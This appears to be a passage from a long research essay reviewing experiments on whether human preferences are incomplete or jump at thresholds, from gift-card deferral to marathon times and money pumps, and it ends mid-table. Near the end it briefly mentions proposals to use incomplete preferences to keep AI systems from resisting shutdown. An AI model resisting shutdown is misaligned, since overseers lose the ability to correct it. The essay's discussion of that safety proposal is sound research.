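People could name only one headset at a time, but in the gift-card study described earlier they could select several options. The 138 subjects in that study had to choose. They were part of a larger experiment, reported in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), which also included 135 people who could decline to choose. Everyone saw 50 menus of two to four options, where each option was a pair of £10 gift cards, and received an option from one of the menus. Deferring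 on that menu cost 30p out of £2.40, and switching to an option they had not selected cost £1.20.

The study compares three models, in which people maximise a utility function, select every undominated option, or select an option only if it is at least as good as all the others and otherwise defer. Gerasimou counts a person's choices as well explained if they are within 10% of a perfect fit, on a measure that treats a partly correct selection as a smaller mistake than a completely wrong one.

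In the figures that Gerasimou published with the data in 2026, the models explain the choices of about 55% of the subjects well, with utility maximisation best for 33% and incomplete preferences best for 22%. According to the 2024 version of the study, a further 10% seemed to select anything good enough, or to want a random choice. The decisions of the remaining subjects, roughly a third, fit none of these descriptions well. These subjects may have been careless or may have used rules that the study didn't test, so their decisions don't directly support either complete or incomplete preferences.

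The 22% is better evidence of incomplete preferences than deferral alone, because the incomplete-preference models also predict which options people select together. In the model with deferral, two options are equally good if the person always selects or rejects them together when both are available, and incomparable if the person never selects either one when both are available. Nearly two thirds of the people with incomplete preferences had some pairs of each kind. The forced treatment separates the two less firmly, because any choices that fit the undominated-choice model with some options equal fit it just as well with those options incomparable.

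However, the models with incomplete preferences are more flexible. There are 4,683 complete rankings of six options if ties are allowed, but more than 200,000 incomplete ones. A model is still very unlikely to fit 50 decisions by chance, but when both kinds of model fit a person's choices fairly well, the larger set of rankings has an advantage. Despite this, utility maximisation was the best explanation for more people.

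As in the headset experiments, people made more consistent choices when they were free to defer. More consistent people also took less time on average, which agrees with the models of evidence accumulation described earlier. But someone who found few of the gift cards incomparable would presumably also be quick and consistent, so response times can't show which explanation is right.

### Testing completeness and transitivity together

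With two goods, any cycle in a shopper's choices across budgets includes a direct reversal between two bundles. With three goods, longer cycles can occur without a direct reversal, so a researcher can test for each separately. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Ever since Ellsberg*, using the choices of 154 people who had each divided 50 budgets among three investments. Each investment paid out in a different state of the world. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions.

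Only 20 people were perfectly consistent. The other 134 made at least one direct reversal, and 25 of them also had longer cycles that contained no direct reversal. Dembo and colleagues interpret direct reversals as failures of completeness, because someone who always maximised a complete preference, even an intransitive one, wouldn't make them. They interpret the longer cycles as failures of transitivity. On this reading, incompleteness is much more common than intransitivity, and people who were only intransitive would be rare.

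The reading assumes that each person was maximising one fixed preference without error. A person with complete preferences who sometimes misjudged an allocation would also make direct reversals. Most of the inconsistencies were small. For the median person, lowering the cutoff for what counts as affordable by 3.6% of each budget removes every cycle, and 7.6% is enough for three quarters of people. Departures from utility maximisation were widespread in the test, but small errors explain them at least as well as incomparability does.

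A group of 168 people who knew all three probabilities chose about as consistently as the group who didn't. This also gives little support to the idea that people couldn't rank investments because they didn't know the probabilities, since one might then expect more reversals in the second group. But people with incomplete preferences might avoid reversals by using a fixed completion rule, such as comparing worst cases.

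Dembo and colleagues also test a model close to that rule. Each way of dividing the unknown two thirds between the two states gives a different expected utility function. The model scores an investment plan by a weighted average of its values under the least and most favourable of these functions. This gives a single complete ranking with a kink where the two uncertain investments pay the same amount. One person put nearly equal amounts into those two investments almost every time, whatever they cost, as the kink predicts.

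The model was better for 43% of people, and worse for 45%, than one that requires equal probabilities for the three states but not expected utility. Its best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half, the value at which the model reduces to ordinary expected utility with equal probabilities. Most people therefore behaved as if they were only slightly cautious about the unknown probabilities. Simulated people who assigned equal probabilities to the states and made random errors showed less of this pattern than the real subjects, so such errors probably can't explain it. But the results don't show whether people considered several sets of probabilities or had one utility function with a kink.

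### Tossing coins and admitting doubt

In an experiment that Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2017, people who faced the same decision several times gave different answers and were often willing to pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. As the earlier table of predictions shows, a random utility model with fresh noise can explain the different answers but not the payment. Paying makes sense for someone who compares worst cases across several utility functions.

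In later work, Agranov and Ortoleva let people set the odds of getting each option, in steps of 10%. When the choice was between a fixed lottery and a sure sum of money, people often mixed the two over a wide range of sums, so they can't have been indifferent throughout. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that this suggests incomplete preferences but could also come from complete preferences that violate the independence axiom. Someone who prefers a mixture to either of its parts may still prefer the mixture after one part improves substantially.

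Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) asked people to choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with the same two possible payoffs but unknown odds, or to let a random device choose for them. The known odds varied from one question to the next, so a person could be indifferent in at most one question. Half of the subjects chose the random device more than once, and Cettolin and Riedl show that this is incompatible with models of complete preferences in this setting.

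In a follow-up experiment, about half of these repeated randomisers were never willing to pay a small amount to use the random device, and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl consider the first group consistent with a multi-utility model in which each utility function comes from a different belief about the odds. The second group seem to value randomisation itself, so their willingness to pay is poor evidence that they couldn't compare the two bets. Someone who wouldn't pay may still have found the bets incomparable.

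In other experiments, people report their doubts directly. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) asked people to compare a lottery with a list of rising sums of money. For each sum, people said whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. People who were unsure about several sums also gave a best estimate of the point at which they would switch. A multi-utility model predicts a range of unsure answers, but such a range could also come from someone with a single utility function who doesn't know it precisely. The best estimate doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because the researchers asked for one whether or not the person had a real switching point.

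People also had no financial reason to report the range accurately, since their payment depended only on their best estimate. Someone could say "unsure" out of modesty without being paid less. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that earlier studies disagree about whether this kind of imprecision contributes much to known violations of expected utility theory.

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) designed a test in which people's choices had real consequences. People could postpone choosing between a lottery and a sum of money for a week, or commit immediately to one of the two with a small bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer count the options as incomparable if the person turns down both the improved lottery and the improved sum to postpone the choice. This resembles the two-sided improvement test. But a person who expects to learn something during the week, or whose tastes may change, also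 has a reason to postpone.

Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that the same person's attitude towards having a choice may vary with their preferences over the options. Neither a general taste for flexibility nor a general dislike of choosing can therefore explain all of the results.

### Who should receive the kidney

People might toss a coin because the options are incomparable, nearly equal or too unpleasant to think about. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested several such explanations in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), partly to help designers of AI systems learn what people value. They asked people which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, given each patient's age, weekly alcohol consumption and number of young dependents.

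In a pilot study, 60 people had to pick a patient and 62 could toss a coin instead. When people had to pick, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes. When a coin was available, people used it for 30% of their answers, and the more popular patient received 89% of the remaining votes. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who used the coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced. This is too high for indifferent people choosing at random, but lower than the 89% among people who picked a patient when they could have used the coin. Many of the people who used the coin seem to have had a weak preference that they didn't want to act on.

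In one experiment, participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney. When the patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants who had to pick overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin instead did so. A multi-utility model in which every function favours less drinking can't explain the coin flips, because the lighter drinker would be better on all of them. A model with a threshold below which differences are too small to settle the choice could explain them. Participants may also have thought it unfair to decide on such trivial grounds, or not wanted to be responsible for the decision.

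In the main study, McElfresh and colleagues asked each person about 40 pairs of patients. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows for how many people each model made the best predictions.

| Model of undecided answers | Coin allowed | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar in value | 29 | 26 |
| The patients are too different in value | 11 | 31 |
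| Both patients have strong claims | 22 | 1 |
| Neither patient has a strong claim | 8 | 1 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logistic noise | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |
| Total | 106 | 132 |

No single model fits everyone best. The model closest to incomparability, in which people are undecided unless one patient is better on every feature, was best for nobody who could use the coin and for only 2 of the 132 who couldn't. This is evidence against the version of the multi-utility model that allows every exchange rate between features. It is less informative about people who accept a narrower range of rates, since they would often prefer a patient who was much younger but drank slightly more. McElfresh and colleagues didn't test a version with a narrower range, and their models all assume that people have an underlying utility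 function.

The other rows also need some caution, because each model learned from only 20 of a person's answers. The neural network memorised many people's answers and then predicted new ones badly, although it was still the best model for some people. The model in which large differences cause indecision predicted a surprising number of forced choices best, even though McElfresh and colleagues call it counter-intuitive and included it only for completeness. Forced answers contain no coin tosses, so they test only very indirectly why someone might want to toss a coin.

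McElfresh and colleagues also predicted the answers of groups, using mixtures of two models with separate utility functions. When participants could choose to flip a coin, these mixtures predicted about as well as the best single model. The second utility function therefore added little, even though it could have represented differences between people as well as conflict within each person.

### Two utility functions and thousands of gambles

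Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea with much more data. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, they collected online choices for nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict how often people would take each gamble. They built existing theories, including expected utility with a single utility function, into some of the networks. The most successful network with a readable theory used two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities, and blended them differently for different pairs of gambles. It predicted almost as well as a network with no theory built in.

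Peterson and colleagues' results are good evidence that one fixed utility function isn't enough to predict choices between gambles. But their network blends its two functions into a score for each gamble instead of requiring them to agree, so it always predicts how often people will choose each gamble and never leaves the two incomparable. They also predicted the choices of groups, so the two functions could describe different people instead of a conflict within one person.

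Some of the complexity may also come from noise. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) looked at pairs of gambles in which one was plainly better because it gave at least as high a chance of reaching every level of prize. Online participants split more evenly between these gambles than one would expect. A neural network trained on laboratory choices, with random errors added, predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them. Drawing from several utility functions can't explain choosing the plainly worse gamble, just as it can't explain choosing job A over A plus 0.5, so a model that does this still needs random error.

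## Experiments that look for jumps in valuation

To look for a jump, a researcher needs to know where it might be. A few thresholds are easy to locate, such as a price of zero, a four-hour marathon time, a moral prohibition and the present moment. People often behave very differently on either side of them, but a steep slope or a kink in the utility function can sometimes produce the same behaviour.

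### A price of zero

In 2007 Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely reported an experiment in which they sold chocolates at a university, one per customer. When a Lindt truffle cost 15 cents and a Hershey's Kiss cost 1 cent, 73% of the people who took a chocolate took the truffle. When both prices fell by a cent, which made the Kiss free, 31% did.

Suppose someone values the truffle at 40 cents and the Kiss at 15. At the original prices, the truffle leaves them 25 cents better off and the Kiss 14 cents. The price cut adds a cent to each gain, so they should still buy the truffle. People who take a chocolate only when it is free could change the percentages, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the number of people who bought a truffle also fell.

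The simplest fix is to add a bonus for anything free, like the bonus for a secure job in the earlier example. *The Role of Social Norms in Zero Price effects* (Zhang, Lane and Grisolia, 2023) does this by adding a term to utility only if the price is zero and the person takes something. The person above would switch to the Kiss if this term were worth more than 11 cents.

Prices come in whole cents, so a function that is very steep between one cent and zero would fit this result as well as one that jumps at zero. The effect could also arise because a free Kiss saves people the trouble of finding a coin. To address this, Shampanier and colleagues repeated the experiment with cafeteria customers who were already paying for other things, and the effect remained.

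Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Iizuka and Shigeoka (2018), in *Is Zero a Special Price?*, studied children's health care in Japan, where most local governments had made outpatient visits free but some charged a flat 200, 300 or 500 yen (about $2, $3 or $5). They collected ten years of these rules from 294 municipalities and matched them to insurance records. They used the response to the small charges to predict demand at a price of zero, and actual demand was higher than predicted. They estimate that even an infinitesimal charge would reduce the probability that a child sees a doctor in a given month by 4.8%, about half the effect of making families pay 10% of the bill.

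However, the smallest flat charge was 200 yen, so the estimate depends on how one extends the demand curve from there to zero. Demand could also fall sharply without a jump in anybody's utility. If many parents think a visit for a mild cold is worth between nothing and 200 yen, a 200-yen charge will deter them all. Iizuka and Shigeoka found that small charges mainly reduced visits by healthier children, as one would expect if those visits were worth little. The chocolate experiment avoids this problem because the difference between the two prices stays the same.

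Ching, Granlund and Sundström (2019), in *Quantifying the Zero-Price Effect in the Field*, studied a choice more like the one between chocolates, using prescriptions in Sweden. They estimate that a zero price reduced the share of patients choosing anything other than the cheapest alternative by 12%. The reduction was 39% among patients with a new diagnosis, who had less of a habit. In an experiment on telephone services in Morocco, Driouchi, Chetioui and Baddou (2011), in *How zero price affects demand?*, also found that more people chose the cheaper option when it was free, even though the price difference was the same. But Drake and colleagues (2021) found no sign of the effect in the take-up of health insurance in Colorado, possibly because of the enrolment rules there.

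Making something free can even reduce total demand for it. Ariely, Uri Gneezy and Ernan Haruvy (2018) let people take as many sweets as they liked. When the sweets were free instead of a cent each, more people took some, but most of them took only one, and total demand fell. A bonus for free things explains why more people took sweets, but not why most of them stopped at one.

Politeness probably explains why people who take a good take less of it when it is free. Zhang and colleagues asked people how socially appropriate it was to take various quantities, and approval fell faster with quantity when goods were free than when they cost one cent each. They then offered real goods to the public. In one version of the free condition they handed the goods out, and in another they took payment and immediately refunded it, so that paying took the same effort as in the one-cent condition. The two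 versions gave quite different results, but people who took something almost always took less when it was free.

Cutting a sweet's price from one cent to zero turns a purchase into a gift, so perhaps the jump is in the social situation and people's valuation of sweets is smooth. Either way, the experiments provide little evidence about incomparability. Taking a cent off both prices made the Kiss free, which gave customers a reason to choose it. If most of them had found the truffle and the Kiss incomparable, the cut would have given them no reason to move towards the Kiss.

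### Round numbers in a marathon

Marathon runners also care about particular numbers, and reaching them takes effort. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, collected 9,524,071 finishing times, mostly from races since 2000. If runners valued every minute about equally, the number of finishers should change gradually from one minute to the next, but it changes abruptly around four hours.

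| Minute of finishing | Runners |
|---|---|
| 3:57 | 96,099 |
| 3:58 | 98,405 |
| 3:59 | 92,970 |
| 4:00 | 71,682 |
| 4:01 | 66,630 |
| 4:02 | 65,049 |

The drop is even larger at three hours, with 51.4% more runners finishing in the minute before the mark than in the minute after it. Smaller drops appear at most of the other half-hours and many ten-minute marks.

Some round-number finishing times bring a real reward because they qualify runners for the Boston Marathon, but three hours has not been a qualifying time since 1989. Official pacemakers don't explain the pattern either, since it also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had none.

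Marathon runners seem to try harder when a round-number finishing time is within reach. In the last 2.195 kilometres of a marathon, runners on course for a time close to four hours slowed by 6–8% relative to their earlier pace, compared with 8–11% for those on course to finish several minutes faster or slower. About a quarter of all runners sped up at the end, but about 35% of those right on target for a round number did.

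These results show that utility behaves unusually at round numbers, but not whether it jumps. Allen and colleagues prove that runners can bunch just ahead of a mark because utility jumps there, because it has a kink there, or because each further minute beyond the mark quickly becomes less valuable.

A jump and a kink can look similar. Suppose a runner loses *d*² points of utility by finishing *d* minutes faster than they otherwise would. With a jump, breaking four hours adds 4 points and finishing time otherwise adds nothing. With a kink, each minute closer to four hours adds 4 points, and each minute cut below four hours adds nothing.

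| Time without a goal | Time with the jump | Time with the kink |
|---|---|---|
| 4:01 | Just under 4:00 | Just under 4:00 |
| 4:03 | 4:03 | 4:01 |
| 4:05 | 4:05 | 4:03 |

In both cases, everyone who would have been up to two minutes late speeds up just enough to break four hours, so the bunches are the same size. With the jump, slower runners don't speed up, because someone heading for 4:03, for example, would have to put in 9 points of effort to gain 4. With the kink, every slower runner finishes two minutes sooner. Only the jump therefore leaves a gap just after four hours.

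The actual numbers have no such gap, and they keep falling for the first few minutes after the mark instead of recovering. This doesn't rule out a jump, because runners can't control their time to the second, and those who try for four hours and just miss would fill the gap. Many others have a different goal or none. When Allen and colleagues simulated the race with each kind of function, both reproduced the general pattern of bunching. They noticed the same difference among slower runners, but using it would require knowing how fast those runners would have been if they hadn't cared about round numbers.

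In prospect theory, beating a goal by *x* minutes is worth *x*^α^ and missing it by *x* minutes is worth −λ*x*^α^, where λ measures how much worse losses are than gains. Tversky and Kahneman had estimated α at 0.88 from choices between gambles, but the kinked function that best fits the times around four hours has α = 0.15. Beating the goal by one minute is then worth 73% as much as beating it by eight minutes, compared with 16% when α = 0.88. The function with α = 0.15 is continuous, but it is vertical at the goal, and a runner whose watch shows whole seconds could hardly distinguish it from one with a jump. Allen and colleagues point out that runners who are unsure of their stamina and want a safety margin could also produce the spread of times, in which case α need not be so low.

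Alex Markle, George Wu and colleagues asked runners how satisfied they were, and found that reported satisfaction jumps when a runner meets their goal and is also steeper among times that miss the goal. But if a faster time is always better, a new scale could remove this jump. The bunching of finishing times is better evidence, because the runners traded time against effort.

Runners' thresholds also change during the race. Some runners passed halfway on pace to beat a given mark by at least 15 minutes, then slowed badly. They still bunched just ahead of that mark, even though it can't have been their original goal. At the 2007 Chicago Marathon, where the temperature approached 32°C, 98.7% of runners were slower in the second half, and only 3.2% of surveyed runners met their goals. The number of finishers still dropped suddenly at 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. Runners who could no longer reach one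 threshold apparently adopted another within an hour or two. A single function with a jump describes such a runner at any given moment, but the runner started the race with a different function.

### Values people say they won't trade

In moral cases, people often describe the threshold themselves. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) studied "protected values", which people refuse to trade for other things, especially money. When Baron and Spranca asked about acts such as destroying natural forests and driving species to extinction, many people said they would not accept such an act however great the benefits.

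That sounds like strict priority, but they also found that people with a protected value tended to be insensitive to quantity, judging it about as wrong to destroy a small amount of what they valued as a large amount. Someone who put the survival of species strictly before money would care a great deal whether one species died out or a hundred. The answers look more like a jump between no violation and any violation, followed by a nearly flat line.

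Baron and Spranca explained this by proposing that protected values come from rules about actions. A person with a rule against destroying forests cares about not taking part in the destruction, and may care less about how much forest is left. This complicates the test of reversing the trade. A person might refuse £1 million to let a forest be cut down and also refuse to pay £1,000 to save it. They might have a rule against selling forests and no rule that requires buying them, but if we look only at forests and money, they seem unable to compare the two.

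The refusals are also less absolute than people claim. In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner challenged people to think of counterexamples to their own absolute rules, and many then stopped calling the rules absolute. People with protected values were more willing to accept a trade when the harm was small or unlikely.

Under a strict priority, any chance of the harm, however small, should outweigh any amount of money. If the jump in valuation is large but finite, a small enough chance can be outweighed. Suppose someone refuses £1 million for a certain violation but accepts £10 for a 1 in a million chance of it. If they maximise expected utility and value each pound equally, the violation is as bad for them as losing some amount between £1 million and £10 million. But people are bad at judging tiny probabilities and may treat 1 in a million as zero, in which case someone with a strict priority would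 also accept the £10.

In *Taboo trade-off aversion* (2018), Caspar Chorus and colleagues estimated such a jump directly. They asked people to choose between transport policies that differed in taxes, travel times and traffic casualties, and added a fixed penalty to the standard logit model for any policy that saved time or money but made people less safe. The estimated penalty was substantial, though people still made some of these trades. The model assumes a jump, because the penalty applies in full to even the smallest such trade. A penalty that rose steeply from zero might have fitted the data as well, since the policies offered only a few levels of harm.

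Other work on taboo trade-offs suggests that people may hide or avoid hesitation because of what it implies about them. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), people judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on saving a boy's life. They thought worse of him if he deliberated at length, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. An experimenter who found quick answers to the first kind of question and slow answers to the second could easily take this as evidence of strict priority in the first case and incomparability in the second, even if the difference in speed partly reflected how people thought a decent person should answer.

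Taboos can also spoil the small-improvement test. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about peace deals that involved giving up something some of them held sacred. Adding money to the deal made those people angrier and more opposed, so they saw the intended improvement as making the deal worse. The two-sided test would detect this because it first checks whether people see each change as an improvement.

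### An extra drop after "now"

Many people would take £100 today over £110 in a week, but would rather have £110 in 53 weeks than £100 in 52. With an ordinary discount rate this is a reversal, because the extra £10 costs a week's wait in both cases. Economists often model it with a formula that David Laibson popularised in 1997:

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is the utility a person gets now, *u*₁ the utility in one week, and so on. The factor δ reduces utility a little for each week of waiting. The factor β, which is less than 1, applies once to all utility that isn't immediate.

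If β is 0.7, δ is 0.99 and each pound is worth one unit of utility, £110 in a week is worth about 76 units (110 × 0.7 × 0.99), so the person takes £100 now. When the choice is between £100 in a year and £110 a week after that, β applies to both payments and doesn't affect the comparison. The extra week reduces the £110 to the equivalent of £108.90, which is still more than £100, so the person waits. The function has a jump at the present moment, and the person always has a definite preference.

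A smooth curve can produce the same reversal. If money *t* weeks away is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.2*t*, then £110 in a week is worth about £92, less than £100 now. If both payments are delayed by another 52 weeks, the £110 is worth £9.48 and the £100 is worth £8.77. This hyperbolic curve is steepest at the start but has no jump. To distinguish it from a curve with a jump, an experimenter would have to offer very short delays and see whether most of the loss of value happens at once. Even then, it isn't obvious how long "now" lasts.

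A later result suggests that the jump may not be at "now". In 2010 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher offered people choices between an immediate and a delayed sum, then added 60 days to both delays. People were about as impatient as before, and seemed to discount from the soonest date on offer. Laibson's formula and an ordinary hyperbolic curve both predict instead that people become more patient once neither payment is immediate.

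Present bias is a useful test case because the same formula also describes a person with two utility functions. Dividing it by β changes no choices and lets us write it as a sum:

*U*/β = (1/β − 1)*u*₀ + (*u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

The first, impatient part counts only what happens now, while the second, patient part discounts everything at a steady rate with no jump. With β at 0.7, the impatient part assigns a value of about 43 to £100 now and 0 to £110 in a week. The patient part assigns them 100 and 108.9. The totals are 143 and 108.9, so the person takes the money now, as before. No set of choices between payments could show whether this person has one function with a jump or adds up two smooth functions, because the two descriptions are algebraically identical.

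Choices can, however, rule out a committee in which each part has a veto. If the two parts had to agree, the person would find £100 now and £110 in a week incomparable, and increasing the delayed payment would not change this, because the impatient part gives every delayed payment a value of zero. If the parts' values are added instead, the person prefers any payment above about £144 in a week to £100 now. People routinely accept a delayed payment if it is large enough, so whatever systems they have for valuing time must trade off against each other.

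### One value signal or two

Behaviour couldn't settle whether there were two systems, so Samuel McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) scanned people's brains as they chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones, with delays from the same day to six weeks. When one of the sums was available immediately, a group of areas that receive signals from the brain's dopamine system, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, was more active. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delays, and when an immediate reward was on offer, they were relatively more active if the person chose to wait. McClure and colleagues identified the first group with the impatient part of the formula and the second with the patient part.

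A simpler explanation is that immediate money is worth more to people than delayed money, so an area that tracked overall value would also be more active when an immediate payment was available. Kable and Glimcher (2007) designed a scanning experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. One option was always $20 immediately, and the other was a larger sum after a delay of six hours to six months. They estimated each person's discount curve from their choices and used it to calculate the value of each delayed offer to that person.

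A system that valued only immediate rewards should have responded the same way throughout, because the immediate reward never changed. Instead, activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value of the delayed offer. These were among the areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system. Both studies scanned fewer than 20 people, but the second is much better evidence about what these areas do, because it contradicted a clear prediction of the theory that they form a purely impatient system.

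More than one system may still affect the choice. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of the rewards' attractiveness did not change. The area seems to help people act on their valuations without being a second source of value. This fits a person with one utility function and imperfect self-control better than a person with two utility functions.

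### The dispute over a common currency

Kable and Glimcher's result supports the broader claim that the brain converts everything it values into a common currency. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) had already found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that fired in proportion to how much the animal valued an offer, whichever juice was offered and wherever it appeared. In people, brain scans show overlapping activity for food, money and other goods. Dino Levy and Glimcher summarized the evidence in *The root of all value* (2012). If they are right, Walasek and Brown's claim that people have no common scale for many of their values is hard to defend.

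Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) dispute that the brain represents economic values in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They accept that neural activity correlates with value, but object that many other things do too, such as how much attention an option attracts and how likely the animal is to choose it. An animal could also learn directly what to do in each situation by strengthening actions that turned out well, without storing a value for anything. A researcher who fitted a utility function to its choices would still find neurons whose activity tracked the fitted values.

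Correlations alone can't answer this, so the best evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the neurons. Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues (2020) electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that were choosing between juices. The stimulation shifted the monkeys' choices in ways the researchers could predict by assuming it had changed the juices' values. This makes it difficult to treat the neurons' activity as a by-product of choosing. It is less clear that the neurons represent the value of everything on one scale, since two juices are easy to compare and the monkeys had practised the comparison thousands of times.

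Benedetto De Martino and Aurelio Cortese (2023) take a position between the two in *Goals, usefulness and abstraction in value-based choice*. They think the brain does compute values, but afresh each time, from whatever goal the person has. If so, scans could show a single value signal in every experiment because each experiment gives people one goal, such as earning money or choosing a snack. Someone deciding between law and music has several goals at once, and we can't tell from scans of people choosing juice and snacks whether the brain has a rule for combining them.

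The brain may not process sacred values with its ordinary value signal. Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) scanned people as they read statements about their values and later offered them up to $100 to sign a document that contradicted what they believed. When people read statements that they later refused to contradict for money, areas linked to rules and to judging right and wrong were more active, but the areas that usually track reward were not. This agrees with Baron and Spranca's idea that protected values are rules about actions. However, a person who refuses $100 may accept a larger sum.

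A value signal matters for incomparability only if people choose by it. An experimenter could check this by running the two-sided improvement test in a scanner, with pairs such as the two jobs. If people notice both improvements, the signal should rise for A plus 0.5 and for B plus 0.5. If it does, but people still don't prefer either improved job to the original version of the other, something other than the signal must be keeping them undecided.

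## Whether incomplete or discontinuous preferences harm the chooser

If people stay undecided between two jobs when they could do better by choosing, evolution or experience might be expected to change that. Wentworth's argument for subagents assumes that selection removes circular preferences because they waste resources, but leaves incomplete ones because they do no harm. If incomplete preferences also cause losses, selection should remove them too, and the argument would favour a mind with a single utility function.

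Even if incomplete or discontinuous preferences harm the chooser, that would not by itself show that people lack them. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, whether or not they do well by their own standards, and it has little effect on a flaw that seldom does harm. Working out an exchange rate between every pair of values might also take more time and effort than avoiding an occasional bad trade is worth. And people sometimes make choices that are bad by their own standards, such as the online participants who took plainly worse gambles in the data that Thomas, Straub and colleagues studied. Arguments about harm are therefore better evidence about how people should choose than about how they actually choose.

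### The swap trap

Someone who accepts any job they don't consider worse than their current one can swap A plus 0.5 for B and then B for A, losing half a point of both meaning and security. They end up worse off according to every one of their utility functions, although they didn't consider either new job worse than the one they gave up for it.

The losses can grow. If the weights on meaning range from 0.3 to 0.7, the same person could go from A plus 1.5 to B, then to A minus 1.5, then to B minus 3. Each swap is between incomparable jobs, but together the swaps lower the person's meaning score from 9.5 to 1 and their security score from 4.5 to 4.

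Someone who has gone from A plus 0.5 to A would also pay a trader a small fee to get back to A plus 0.5, and the trader could then start again. This is a money pump, which *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines as paying a fee and returning to an earlier decision position.

Circular preferences are more dangerous than incomplete ones, because someone who has them wants to make every trade in the circle. The person who compared three apartments by counting wins, for example, would pay for each trade and end up with the apartment they started with. Someone with incomplete preferences has no reason to make either swap in the trap and can refuse both. Whether they fall into it depends on their completion rule, and the habit Mandler describes, of keeping what one has, is enough to avoid it. Someone with a single fixed ranking can't fall into the trap, even if the ranking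 contains a jump or a strict priority, because each job they accept is at least as good as the last.

### Remembering what one turned down

Keeping what one has avoids the trap but is very conservative. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the looser rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who swapped A plus 0.5 for B may not then take A, but they were free to take B. Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenges a common claim in arguments about advanced AI. The claim is that, according to certain theorems, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility must follow a dominated strategy, meaning that they could have followed another strategy they prefer. Sami Petersen later formalised the idea and showed that people with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies however many choices they face.

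The rule requires people to remember what they gave up. Two people in job B may have identical preferences, but if one of them gave up A plus 0.5 to get there, only the other may accept A. Someone who forgets what they gave up can still fall into the trap. Someone who keeps what they have needs to know only their current job. Taken literally, the rule is also too strict. If a person turned down A plus 1 ten years ago and has since lost their job, the rule forbids them to take A, even though they should take it if the alternative is unemployment.

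Avoiding harm also requires foresight. Suppose someone can accept A today, or wait until tomorrow and choose between B and A plus 0.5. A rule that considers only the options they have already turned down lets them take A, because they haven't turned anything down yet. But waiting and then taking A plus 0.5 would be better. To avoid this mistake, they have to compare whole plans before making the first choice.

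Foresight without memory isn't enough either. Imagine that someone in job A will get four offers, one at a time, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

1. A minus 0.1
2. A minus 0.2
3. B
4. B minus 0.1

A person who turns down all four offers keeps A. But a cautious person may reason backwards from the last offer. They might accept B minus 0.1 then, since it is incomparable with A, so they had better accept B at the third offer. At the second offer they would therefore be choosing between A minus 0.2 and B, and might take either. Turning down the first offer thus risks ending up with A minus 0.2 and cannot lead to anything better than A minus 0.1. So they accept A minus 0.1, and end up a tenth of a point worse off than if they had turned down every offer.

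Thornley's rule removes the danger. Someone who trusts themselves to follow it can safely turn down the first offer, because they know they won't take A minus 0.2 after refusing A minus 0.1, or B minus 0.1 after refusing B.

Sticking to a plan in this way is a form of "resolute choice", which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls its psychological feasibility a "fundamental problem", because a plan may require people to act against what they prefer when the time comes. Thornley's rule is easier to follow. If it forbids an option, it also forbids every worse one, so as long as it allows something, the person never has to pass over a job for one they like less.

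### Why subagents might merge

A person can avoid every loss and still miss out on gains. Wentworth changed his mind about subagents for this reason and credits the argument to "Nate" (Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher). He and David Lorell set it out in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

In the example, John and David share a pizza. A trader repeatedly offers to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. The table gives their utilities and the chance that they end up with each topping if they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

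| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | With vetoes | With a contract | With a randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
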